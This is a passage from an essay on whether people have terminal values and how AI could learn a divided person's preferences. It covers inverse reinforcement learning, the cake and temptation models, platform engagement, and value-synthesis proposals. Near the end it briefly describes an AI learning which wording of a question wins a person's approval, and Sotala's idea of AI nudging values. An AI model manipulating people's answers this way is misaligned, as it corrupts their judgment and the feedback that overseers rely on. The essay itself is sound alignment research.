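If he corrects the principle first, its figure falls from 8% to 3.5%, because his feelings make him doubt that distance is irrelevant. When he then corrects the feeling, its figure rises from 2% to about 3.1%. After more rounds, both settle at 3.2%. If he corrects the feeling first, perhaps by imagining the distant children more vividly, its figure rises from 2% to 6.5%. The principle's figure then falls only to about 6.9%, and both settle at 6.8%. He ends up consistent either way, and he could know the same facts in both cases.

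He could avoid the problem of order by correcting both at once and settling at 5%. But this assumes that his feelings and his principles deserve equal trust, which is part of what he is trying to decide.

Giovanni could use whichever method of reflection he trusts now, but he may be as divided about methods as he is about charity. It is also unclear why his opinions about how to reflect should overrule his other opinions, since he could reasonably reject a method because it told him to give up something he loved. He could instead use the method his ideal self would choose, but he would first need to know which self is ideal. Many bad methods would also produce a self who approves of them. A man brainwashed into making paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips.

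Carlsmith thinks some choices would be mistakes even if the ideal versions of a person disagreed about much else. Hardly any plausible ideal version of a person would want to spend his life eating bricks, for example, so doing that would be a mistake. But he also thinks that people have to decide how far to trust their possible selves, and that these decisions partly create their values. A man who learned that his ideal self would be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, could refuse to follow that self.

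This is a strong argument against treating an ideal self as an authority that already exists to be consulted. It is a much weaker argument against the everyday practice of correcting mistakes. Alfred, for example, can learn that his puppy is a robot without choosing among possible selves.

### The rational chooser inside the shopper

Economists have a similar problem, because they usually measure welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied. When someone's choices are inconsistent, many economists try to work out what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification" and defends it as a way to measure welfare.

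*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that preference purification assumes a rational chooser trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell contains everything psychologists have studied, such as hunger and limited attention. The chooser has stable preferences and reasons perfectly, but nobody has explained how such a chooser could work or shown that people have one.

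In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and then said whether they would sell it for the same sums. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The difference is odd, because everyone could leave with either a mug or money. But we can't tell from the difference whether the choosers valued the mug too little or the sellers valued it too much.

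Rules of consistency don't settle such questions. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They also choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million, and many choose the gamble on the larger prize.

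The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from each. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2.5 million), and the second implies the reverse. Expected utility theory requires one of these choices to change, but it doesn't determine which.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Households sometimes pay more than they need to for electricity because the tariffs are confusing, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less for the same thing. It is harder to tell whether choosing a Mars bar over an apple is a mistake. Office workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. We can explain why hunger makes the Mars bar more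 tempting without knowing whether the hungry worker or the full one has chosen correctly.

Defenders of this kind of economics usually reply that they don't need an inner chooser. Douglas Bernheim, who has answered Sugden's criticisms at length, developed an approach with Antonio Rangel that works directly with people's choices. An economist first sets aside choices people made while misunderstanding their options. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available.

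Suppose one student values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. In both situations she prefers the mug to $2 and prefers $10 to the mug, so the economist can say which is better for her. At $5, she takes the money when choosing but keeps the mug when selling, so the economist can't say which is better. This reply rebuts the charge that economists must believe in a perfect chooser. But economists who accept it must give up on finding a single true price, unless someone can show that she misunderstood one of the offers.

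Others have tried to keep purification without assuming an inner chooser. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes reasoning well from having consistent preferences, and argues that purified preferences need only be consistent. But more than one set of preferences can be consistent, since a student could value the mug at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both. Sugden still thinks that most economists who give advice of this kind rely on an inner chooser with no basis in psychology, and he prefers to judge markets by the opportunities they give people.

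None of this shows that people lack terminal values, since someone can have ends without a fixed rate of exchange between them.

### Reward as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell propose that reflection is a kind of discovery. They point out that people talk as if they had beliefs about their own values, as when someone says "I thought I wanted that job, but I didn't." In their account, the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about what it values, much as it treats light reaching the eye as evidence about where things are.

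Suppose a woman tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and loves the taste, so she concludes that eating them is good. Then she learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. Her disgust counts against eating them, but she may decide that it comes from a built-in aversion to putting insects in her mouth and doesn't reflect her values.

Statisticians call this "explaining away". Suppose there is a 30% chance that escamoles are bad by her own standards and an independent 30% chance that she has the aversion, and that either would cause disgust. The chance of disgust is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. If she feels disgust, the chance that escamoles are bad by her standards rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.51, or about 59%. If she then learns that she has the aversion, that chance falls back to 30%, since the aversion is enough to explain what she felt.

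A person's beliefs about her values might still not refer to anything real. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a fictional character. Harry exists only in books and films, but readers can learn about him and predict what he will do because those works portray him consistently. Similarly, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values would explain most of her rewards. They accept that people's rewards may turn out not to fit any such set.

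They also distinguish between a change in values and a change in beliefs about them. If pregnancy changes what a woman finds rewarding for years, her values have changed. If a man who thought he wanted power finds that he can't bear to mistreat anyone to get it, he may have learned something that was true of him all along.

It is hard to decide which rewards to trust. One reader gave the example of someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when ill. Perhaps illness distorts the rewards, or perhaps this person values singing only when healthy. Both descriptions fit every reward the person has ever felt. Wentworth replied that useful quantities often remain slightly uncertain even when we have all the data. In a standard statistical model of a gas, for example, knowing the speed of every particle doesn't quite determine the temperature.

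But the uncertainty about the gas is tiny, whereas people can disagree completely about whether a drug helps them see what they love or interferes with their judgment. Another reader objected that people who taste escamoles for the first time learn about escamoles, not about their own values. The theory seems most useful when someone already has a fairly consistent pattern of likes and dislikes and has misread it.

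### Compiling values from conflicting parts

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, starts from shard theory, in which past rewards have left people with many influences on their behavior that depend on context. Ruthenis thinks this account is incomplete because people sometimes change faster than old influences should allow. A man who has eaten pork all his life may give it up within a week after an argument convinces him that pigs are sentient. Ruthenis therefore adds a planner, which looks for plans that satisfy as many of the influences as possible.

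The planner has to interpret these influences, which is difficult because many of them are not goals. Someone who freezes at the sight of a spider could treat the reaction as a fault and get rid of it through therapy, or as a value and try to live where there are no spiders. A man with a strict upbringing might interpret his habit of honesty as a rule he must never break, or as a useful way to make people happy, in which case he would lie when a lie would make them happier. Ruthenis thinks there are often several valid ways to turn the same influences into values.

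This explains why intelligent people can reflect carefully and still adopt an ideology they later regret, since the planner can reason badly. It also fits Giovanni, who has to decide whether his calm about distant children is a value or a lack of imagination.

Ruthenis also claims that satisfying all these influences is a person's terminal value, and that this value stays the same even if the person gains or loses a religion. This is less convincing. A believer who prays for her son wants him to be safe, and she would be puzzled to hear that she really wants to satisfy the parts of her mind. Satisfying them may be what the planner does, but that doesn't make it her goal.

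### Adopting a life goal

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on ethics without objective moral truths, gives the largest role to commitment. He says a person has a "life goal" if she wants something for its own sake and has taken on an "optimizing mindset" towards it, which means she tries not to lose the goal, pursues it in every part of her life and looks for better ways to achieve it. A doctor has only a "life plan" if she works hard to save her patients but never considers whether another job or a donation would save more people.

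Gloor thinks people choose life goals in much the same way as they choose what to do at the weekend. Someone deciding whether to go skiing imagines going and staying at home, and keeps redescribing the two options until one feels right. If he goes, he sees the cold as a chance to build resilience, and if he stays, he sees it as a good reason to stay. A demanding goal such as reducing poverty may seem like a burden until someone commits to it, and then the difficulty becomes part of what makes it meaningful. Some people never make such a commitment.

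In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor considers whether ideal reflection could settle what a person values. Someone might retreat to a mansion by a lake with a superintelligent adviser and run simulations to learn what she would have believed if she had read certain books in a different order. She would still have to decide whom to bring, since both solitude and her friends' approval could distort her thinking. With the outside world on pause, she might also lose the sense of urgency that makes some people devote their lives to a cause. Gloor concludes that she would discover some things about herself but also have to form convictions, and that there is no ideal moment to start forming them.

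Gloor's definition is much stricter than the usual one for a terminal value. The doctor may want her patients to live for their own sake, even if she forgets about medicine on Saturdays. So many people could lack life goals and still have terminal values. They may lack the kind that would guide a helper in every part of their lives. A goal that someone adopted deliberately can also be terminal, like a new father's love for his daughter.

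### If Giovanni had a copy

These theories make different predictions about two exact copies of Giovanni. Suppose one studies moral philosophy and then works with poor families abroad, while the other does the same things in the opposite order. After ten years they meet and compare what they have learned.

If Wentworth and Lorell are right and Giovanni's rewards fit one set of values, both copies have been learning about that same set. Their views should have converged as they gained experience, and should converge further once they share their evidence. They also began with the same assumptions, which removes one reason two strangers might interpret the same rewards differently. The copies could still disagree if one had avoided experiences that would have changed his mind. If one had become a father and his rewards had changed, they might now have different values to discover.

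Ruthenis would expect more lasting differences. One copy might have concluded that he owes the same to every child, and the other that he owes most to the people around him. Each could understand how the other reached his view from the same feelings and habits, even if neither had made a mistake. They might then become more different, because each would encourage the habits that suited his view and try to lose the rest.

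On Gloor's account, one copy of Giovanni might make ending child poverty his life goal while the other never adopts a life goal. Discussing their views might not lead them to agree, since part of having a life goal is guarding it against change. But if Giovanni had a life goal before anyone copied him, both copies would probably still have it.

To test whether reflection discovers terminal values or creates them, researchers could randomly assign people to learn the same things in different orders, then see whether the groups still disagreed. If the groups agreed, that would be some evidence that reflection discovers values, although a shared culture could also explain it. If they disagreed, the order might have led people to form different values, or people might just be reluctant to admit that they had been wrong.

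Whether reflection discovers values or creates them probably depends on the question being considered. Both copies of Giovanni would stop worrying about a robot puppy's happiness once they knew what it was, but they might never agree on how much to give away. The Americans in the survey about communist journalists gave very different answers depending on which question came first, though they hadn't spent ten years reflecting on it.

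## How can an AI be told, or learn, what a divided person values?

An AI assistant that managed Giovanni's money couldn't wait ten years for him to finish reflecting. It could ask him how much he wants to give away, but his answer would depend on whether he was thinking about his principles or his feelings. Many researchers have hoped that a machine could instead learn what people want by watching what they do.

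The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

People make mistakes, so most versions assume that they choose better options more often, but not always. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its utility, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Suppose β is 1 and a woman's utility for tea is 1 higher than for coffee. She is then 2.72 times as likely to choose tea, so she chooses it 73% of the time. A machine that observes her choices can work backwards to the difference in utility, since the natural logarithm of 73 ÷ 27 is about 1. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers make similar assumptions when they train language models on people's comparisons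 between answers.

The formula treats mistakes as random, but many are not. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a test in which children see one tray with five treats and another with two, and receive the treats on the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. A machine that used the formula would conclude that the children prefer two treats to five.

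### Behaviour that fits any goal

More data can't always correct such errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which includes all the person's biases and turns R into behaviour, p(R). Even if a machine could predict exactly what someone would do in every situation, that would give it only p(R), not p and R separately.

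Suppose a man always takes the stairs. The natural explanation is that he likes exercise and plans sensibly, but he would also take the stairs if he disliked exercise and always did the worst thing for his reward function. If p is a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour, then the anti-rational planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). His reward might instead be 1 for whatever he actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, which would make him perfectly rational even when he left his keys in the door. Or he might want nothing and have a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

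Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for all of the man's behaviour is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit him will produce that behaviour once a short instruction, of perhaps 100 bits, applies one to the other, so they must take at least 999,900 bits. The theory that he is rewarded for whatever he does needs the million bits and perhaps 200 more to turn behaviour into a reward function and add a simple planner. A sensible explanation can therefore be at most 300 bits shorter.

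They conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer, because it would have to record how much each bias distorts each choice, including why arbitrary numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, which people dispute. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's puzzle in 1974, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The conjecture may be wrong, and all these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language. But even if the sensible explanation were short, its mirror image would be almost as short, since it only adds two minus signs.

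People infer each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that engineers would have to build such assumptions into a machine because it can't learn them from observation. These assumptions easily rule out the anti-rational planner, which would mean that people are trying to be miserable and failing. Choosing between two sensible explanations is harder, because people may not agree about them.

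### The cake on the counter

Suppose a man eats cake eight days out of ten when it is on the kitchen counter, and two days out of ten when it is in a cupboard. The following three models of him fit this behavior equally well.

In the first case, he would like a slice every day but is forgetful. He remembers the cake on eight days out of ten when he can see it and on two out of ten when he can't. In the second case, he wants to stick to a diet and never wants to have eaten cake, but he gives in to an impulse, more often when he can see the cake. In the third case, seeing or smelling cake often gives him an appetite for it. He eats it when he has the appetite and doesn't miss it otherwise.

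The table shows on how many days out of ten he would get what he wants.

| Model of the man | Cake on the counter | Cake in the cupboard | Best help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful cake lover | 8 | 2 | Leave it out |
| Tempted dieter | 2 | 8 | Put it away |
| Eats when he has an appetite | 10 | 10 | Leave him alone |

Watching him for another year wouldn't make any of these models more likely than the others, because all three predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the general point that no data can change the relative probability of two theories of preference that always make the same predictions. A helper who started out thinking the three models equally likely would expect him to get what he wants on 6.7 days out of ten, wherever the cake was.

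Other kinds of behaviour might help. If the man paid a colleague to take the leftovers home, most people would conclude that he was on a diet, assuming that what he arranges in advance is better evidence of his goals than what he reaches for. But he might have made the arrangement only because his wife was listening. Behaviour may also reveal neither of two conflicting wants. Alexey Turchin gives the example of someone who wants a cake and wants to diet about equally, and so does nothing.

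### Building temptation into the model

Some researchers have tried to account for impulses. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) imagine Alice, who takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Her behaviour makes sense if she set off for the café and gave in to temptation on the way. It makes little sense if she simply preferred vegetarian food, since she stopped at the doughnut shop, or if she wanted doughnuts all along, since another branch was closer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

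Evans and colleagues' method infers a person's preferences, beliefs and weakness for immediate rewards together. In one example, someone buys doughnuts on two trips and goes to the café on the third. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Their method gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, which is only slightly better than even. When the researchers asked 120 people to explain walks like Alice's and Beth's, the most popular explanations were that the walker was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the method's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that people are right about Alice.

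*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a person as having two reward functions instead of one. In its example of a man on a diet, the impulsive system values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the deliberative system values the smoothie at 1 and the doughnut at −1. The deliberative system makes the final decision, but overriding the impulse carries an effort penalty proportional to the reward the impulsive system gives up.

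Suppose the multiple is 3. Once effort is subtracted, the smoothie is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to the deliberative system and the doughnut is worth −1, so the man eats the doughnut. Now suppose he is ordering for tomorrow. If the impulsive system counts tomorrow's rewards at half their value and the deliberative system counts them at nine tenths, the smoothie is worth 0.9 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.6 and the doughnut −0.9, so he orders the smoothie. If he ate doughnuts every morning, an ordinary method would infer that he wanted them, and an assistant might start having them delivered. Peysakhovich's method estimates the two reward functions that best explain his behaviour, then uses the deliberative one to decide what to do for him.

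### Platforms that measure impulse

Companies already make this mistake on a large scale, according to *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022). The paper compares an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill it, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

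In their model, each item on a platform has some chance of hooking the user, who then goes on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, the deliberative system decides whether to stay. Suppose a woman wants to watch ten videos on average. Each is worth 1.5 to her, compared with 1 for whatever else she would be doing, so she would gain 10 × 0.5 = 5 from a visit if she could always stop when she wanted. But if each video has a 50% chance of hooking her, she watches one more on average after she has had enough. That video is worth nothing to her, and she gives up the 1 she would have got from doing something else, so she watches 11 and gains 4.

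The platform could then choose videos with an 80% chance of hooking her. She would watch four extra videos on average, for a total of 14, and gain only 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1. If the platform instead found better material, so that she wanted to watch 13 videos and watched one extra, she would again watch 14 but gain 13 × 0.5 − 1 = 5.5. A company that looked only at how long people stayed would see no difference between these changes.

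If the chance of being hooked rose to 90%, she could expect nine extra videos and a loss of 4. If she realised this, she would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some people delete their accounts after using a platform more than almost anyone else. The platform in the model is trying to make users happy, so the result doesn't depend on greed. The platform would do better with other evidence, such as asking people afterwards whether they were glad they had stayed.

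Asking people afterwards is better only if the self that answers has the right to judge the self that watched. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the deliberative system's preferences as the person's actual ones, and Peysakhovich says that his measure of welfare requires this assumption. Evans and colleagues are less explicit, but when they say that Alice prefers the café, they mean that it is worth more to her when nearness doesn't count. So each method assumes from the start which part of a person to believe. We couldn't use any of them to find out whether the hidden or the conscious part of Wei Dai's imaginary agent holds its real goals.

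It is reasonable to assume that someone's plan to avoid crisps reflects their true goals and that their craving is a temptation. The same assumption would lead an assistant to help a woman with anorexia starve, because her plans to eat less may be careful and consistent while her hunger pulls the other way.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, worries about siding with the part of the mind that explains itself, because that part may devote much of its effort to tracking what other people approve of. If so, an AI that learned values from it would learn the norms of the person's society and miss any of the person's wants that don't fit them. If a nurse said she ought to read more novels and watch fewer silly videos, it would be hard to tell whether this was her considered view or only what people like her are supposed to say.

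### People who are still learning

People may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that how much a machine can infer from watching such people depends on how they learn what they like.

The first kind of learner has "no regret", which means that its average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero over time. Suppose a man eats at the same canteen 10,000 times, each meal is worth between 0 and 1, and he loses at most 100 in total compared with always ordering the best dish. A machine that assumed he liked his last order best would lose at most 101, so it can find his favourite dish almost as fast as he does.

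A machine that watches what a man orders for lunch can't necessarily learn anything else about his tastes. Suppose he orders soup every day. Perhaps he loves soup and dislikes everything else, or perhaps he likes every dish equally and sees no reason to change. Any estimate of how much he likes the other dishes must be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and watching him order more soup will never correct it. The machine therefore can't tell whether he would mind if the kitchen ran out of soup.

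The second kind of learner keeps ordering dishes that are not the best, but orders them less often the worse they seem. As with tea and coffee, the machine can infer how good each dish seems to him from how often he orders it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the man's own estimates improve fast enough, the machine's total error grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of meals. Its average error per meal after 10,000 meals would then be roughly a tenth of what it was after 100.

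The machine therefore learns more from a man who keeps making mistakes than from one who has stopped making them. But this holds only if his mistakes follow the formula and the machine knows how error-prone he is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't account for the limits of human minds, since a person would have to know exactly what each option is worth to choose as it requires.

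Both results also assume that there is one fixed reward function for the man to discover. That may be nearly true when he is choosing lunch, but it is much less likely when someone listens to difficult music hoping to come to love it. The machine would treat his early boredom as an error that he later corrected, when he may instead have acquired a new taste.

### Beliefs that act like wants

All these methods also try to separate what a person wants from what the person believes. Kulveit doubts that this is possible. His best guess, which builds on Karl Friston's theory of prediction, is that part of the brain "predicts" being well fed, and that this prediction also serves as a goal. Hunger would then be the mismatch between the prediction and the person's actual state, which drives the person to get food.

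Suppose a man's brain strongly predicts that he will fail. He may then bring about his own failure, for instance by not preparing for a job interview. An observer could say that he wants to fail, or that he wants the job but is irrationally pessimistic. If Kulveit is right, his brain may contain nothing that corresponds to this distinction.

A reader of Kulveit's essay objected that the problem doesn't depend on Friston's theory, because different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same choices in ordinary decision theory too. For example, a man might carry an umbrella because he thinks rain is 20% likely and rates getting wet at −10, or because he thinks it is 40% likely and rates getting wet at −5. Either way, he expects to lose 2 without the umbrella. An observer could try to tell which is true by offering him bets on the weather, but would have to assume that he valued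 money equally on wet and dry days.

There may be hope in the pessimist's case too. If a friend gave him some practice interviews that went well and he then started to prepare, it would make sense to attribute his earlier behaviour to a belief. Even if the brain has no separate store of goals, we can still ask which of a person's tendencies persist when their expectations change.

Kulveit points out that an AI asking people what they want could get different subsystems to answer by wording its questions differently. The man with the cake would probably respond differently to "Would you like something nice?" than to a question about how his diet was going, and an AI that needed his approval could learn which question got it.

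### Combining a person's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong accepts that people's preferences are contradictory and incomplete, and proposes to build a utility function from them. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference, while people supply the assumptions and the method for combining preferences.

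Armstrong starts with what he calls partial preferences, which exist in people's mental models of particular situations. Someone who pictures walking home in the rain, then pictures taking the bus instead, may prefer the bus without considering the fare or time of day. The AI would collect many such judgments, weigh them and combine them into one utility function. It would also take account of what people want their preferences to be. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences.

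For example, suppose the man with the cake rates a slice at +4 when he imagines the taste and −3 when he imagines his next blood test. The sum is +1, so the AI would leave the cake out. If he also wished that he cared half as much about taste, and the AI gave this wish full effect, the sum would be 2 − 3 = −1 and the AI would put the cake away. The result depends on how much Armstrong's procedure lets his wish change the weight of his other preferences.

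Armstrong hopes that many different ways of combining preferences would give acceptable results, without claiming that any one is uniquely correct, and he wants some guarantee against terrible results. He considers an AI that ends all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. He expects that an intelligent AI would avoid this because it would see that most people's partial preferences clearly count against a life of total loneliness. A critic replied that if a separate procedure produces the utility function first, the AI's intelligence comes too late to correct it. Leaving more of the inference to the AI would help, but then people would have to trust the AI before it had learned what they wanted.

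Turchin has a different objection, which is that he has no preference between tea and coffee until someone asks. He then pictures something like a large coffee and a small tea, and what he pictures depends on the question. Armstrong answers that a person's general tastes, and their views about how to make such choices, could determine the preference. That may be enough for drinks, but it is less clear that it would be enough for a choice unlike any the person had faced before.

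### Looking for values in feelings

Sotala proposes that human values are concepts the brain has come to associate with good or bad feelings, because situations that fit those concepts brought rewards or punishments in the past. An AI would first find out what a person's brain treats as rewarding, then map how the person feels about various concepts, and use the map to predict how the person would judge something new.

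He illustrates the advantage with a legal case. American law traditionally held that landowners owned the air above their land without limit, so airliners would have been trespassing on every farm they crossed. Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. A machine given only people's preference for unlimited ownership could not have inferred that landowners would lose little by giving up the high air. It would also have needed information about why they cared about owning land.

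Sotala's account also allows for terminal values, which he calls intrinsic. These are concepts that a person still cares about after they stop leading to the original reward, such as mathematics for the woman who first studied it to please her parents.

The proposal is weaker on the divided mind. Since wanting and liking are separate, Sotala has to choose between them, and he chooses liking because compulsions seem less important than things people enjoy. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. This choice would handle a craving for cigarettes well, but it could neglect the goal of someone determined to finish a book she hates writing. Sotala also concedes that the account doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

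Where values conflict, Sotala suggests that an AI could predict how the person would resolve the conflict by considering each side until one felt right. The result might depend on the order in which the person considered the sides, as it did for Giovanni. Sotala sees this partly as an opportunity, because an AI could nudge people towards whichever values would be easiest to satisfy, if they approved of this according to their present values. But someone of two minds about being nudged might approve or not depending on when the AI asked.

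### Serving a role instead of a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to design AI to satisfy people's preferences. People construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and those preferences change with time and context. An AI that aimed only to satisfy them would have no guidance when they conflicted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead meet standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be what a good assistant does.

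They accept learning from preferences in some narrow tasks, where people may be quite willing to trade one thing against another. A route planner could learn that a driver will pay a £2 toll to save ten minutes, without any information about what she wants from life.

A role can also settle some conflicts within a person. We expect a good pharmacist to question a sudden request for a dangerous quantity of pills, but not to comment on a customer's taste in shampoo. The proposal still needs a standard for what a good assistant does when its user is divided, and this brings back some of the original problem. People will disagree about that standard, and a society's norms can be bad, as in Huckleberry Finn's town, where a good servant would have been expected to help him turn Jim in.

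*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It reports that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute, and 87% relied in some way on maximising utility. It recommends drawing on anthropology, which studies values as part of how particular communities live.

The figures probably exaggerate how dominant preferences are in the field as a whole, because the researchers began with four well-known papers on training AI with human feedback and then chose from papers that cited them. Readers also often disagreed about how to classify the papers. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing. They agreed more often on whether a paper used preferences, and a striking number of papers about human values don't explain what values are. An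 anthropologist's description of a community would give an AI a much richer idea of what the members care about, but not of which side to take when a member disagrees with the others or has conflicting values himself.

Turchin, who doubts that human values exist, suggests doing without them. Engineers could confine an AI or limit its abilities, use detailed models of whole brains, or have it follow laws and direct orders. He would be content with an AI that brought him tea when he asked, without killing his cat or filling the universe with teapots. This requires much less of the machine, but orders can conflict as easily as wants. If the man says on Monday to refuse him cake and on Friday to bring him some, an obedient AI still has to decide which order to follow.

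### What two AI companies tell their models

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what people immediately want, the deeper goals behind their requests and their long-term well-being. It warns against serving short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend does them good. Anthropic also accepts that people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it.

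OpenAI puts more weight on what people ask for. The October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, tells them to serve what people value, within boundaries that the company sets. They should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person values. This leaves room for exceptions when something else shows more clearly what the person wants.

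The companies may differ little in practice, since Anthropic also tells Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions. But appealing to what someone would endorse on reflection leaves open how they would reflect, and appealing to instructions leaves open which ones to follow. Both companies leave much of this to the model's judgment.

### If people have no terminal values

Some of these proposals would fail if people had no terminal values. A method that looks for one fixed reward function behind all of someone's behaviour would be looking for something that didn't exist. It would still return whichever function fit best, and its users might not be able to tell that this function only summarised past behaviour. An AI that pursued that function in new situations could do things that no part of the person had ever wanted.

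Methods that side with the deliberative system don't require a person to have terminal values. The man might diet for his health, want health so that he can work, and work for the sake of something else. Putting the cake away would still help him as long as his considered view of cake was steady. These methods would fail if his considered views changed as easily as his impulses.

If people have no terminal values, Armstrong's procedure could still be used, because it combines whatever preferences they have. But the resulting utility function would be partly invented, and people would need a reason to accept it over the others that the same preferences could have produced. The constructive versions of extrapolated volition have the same problem. Sotala's list of intrinsic values would be empty, but an AI could still learn what people enjoy and what distresses them.

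Rules for a role and direct orders would be least affected. A bank can carry out a customer's instructions without knowing what she ultimately wants from her money. The people who write the rules would have divided minds too, but they could revise any that turned out badly.

An AI could also protect people from things that nearly everyone wants to avoid. A reader of Turchin's essay pointed out that at almost any moment, almost nobody wants to be injured, to be hated by all their friends or to lose someone they love. Kulveit expects even the parts of a divided mind to agree that it is better not to die horribly. An AI could act on this without deciding whether safety is a terminal value or a means to something else.

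Agreement of this kind won't settle what to do about the cake, but a helper could make a small change that the man can easily undo. It could put the cake in the cupboard, tell him where it is, and see whether he moves it back.
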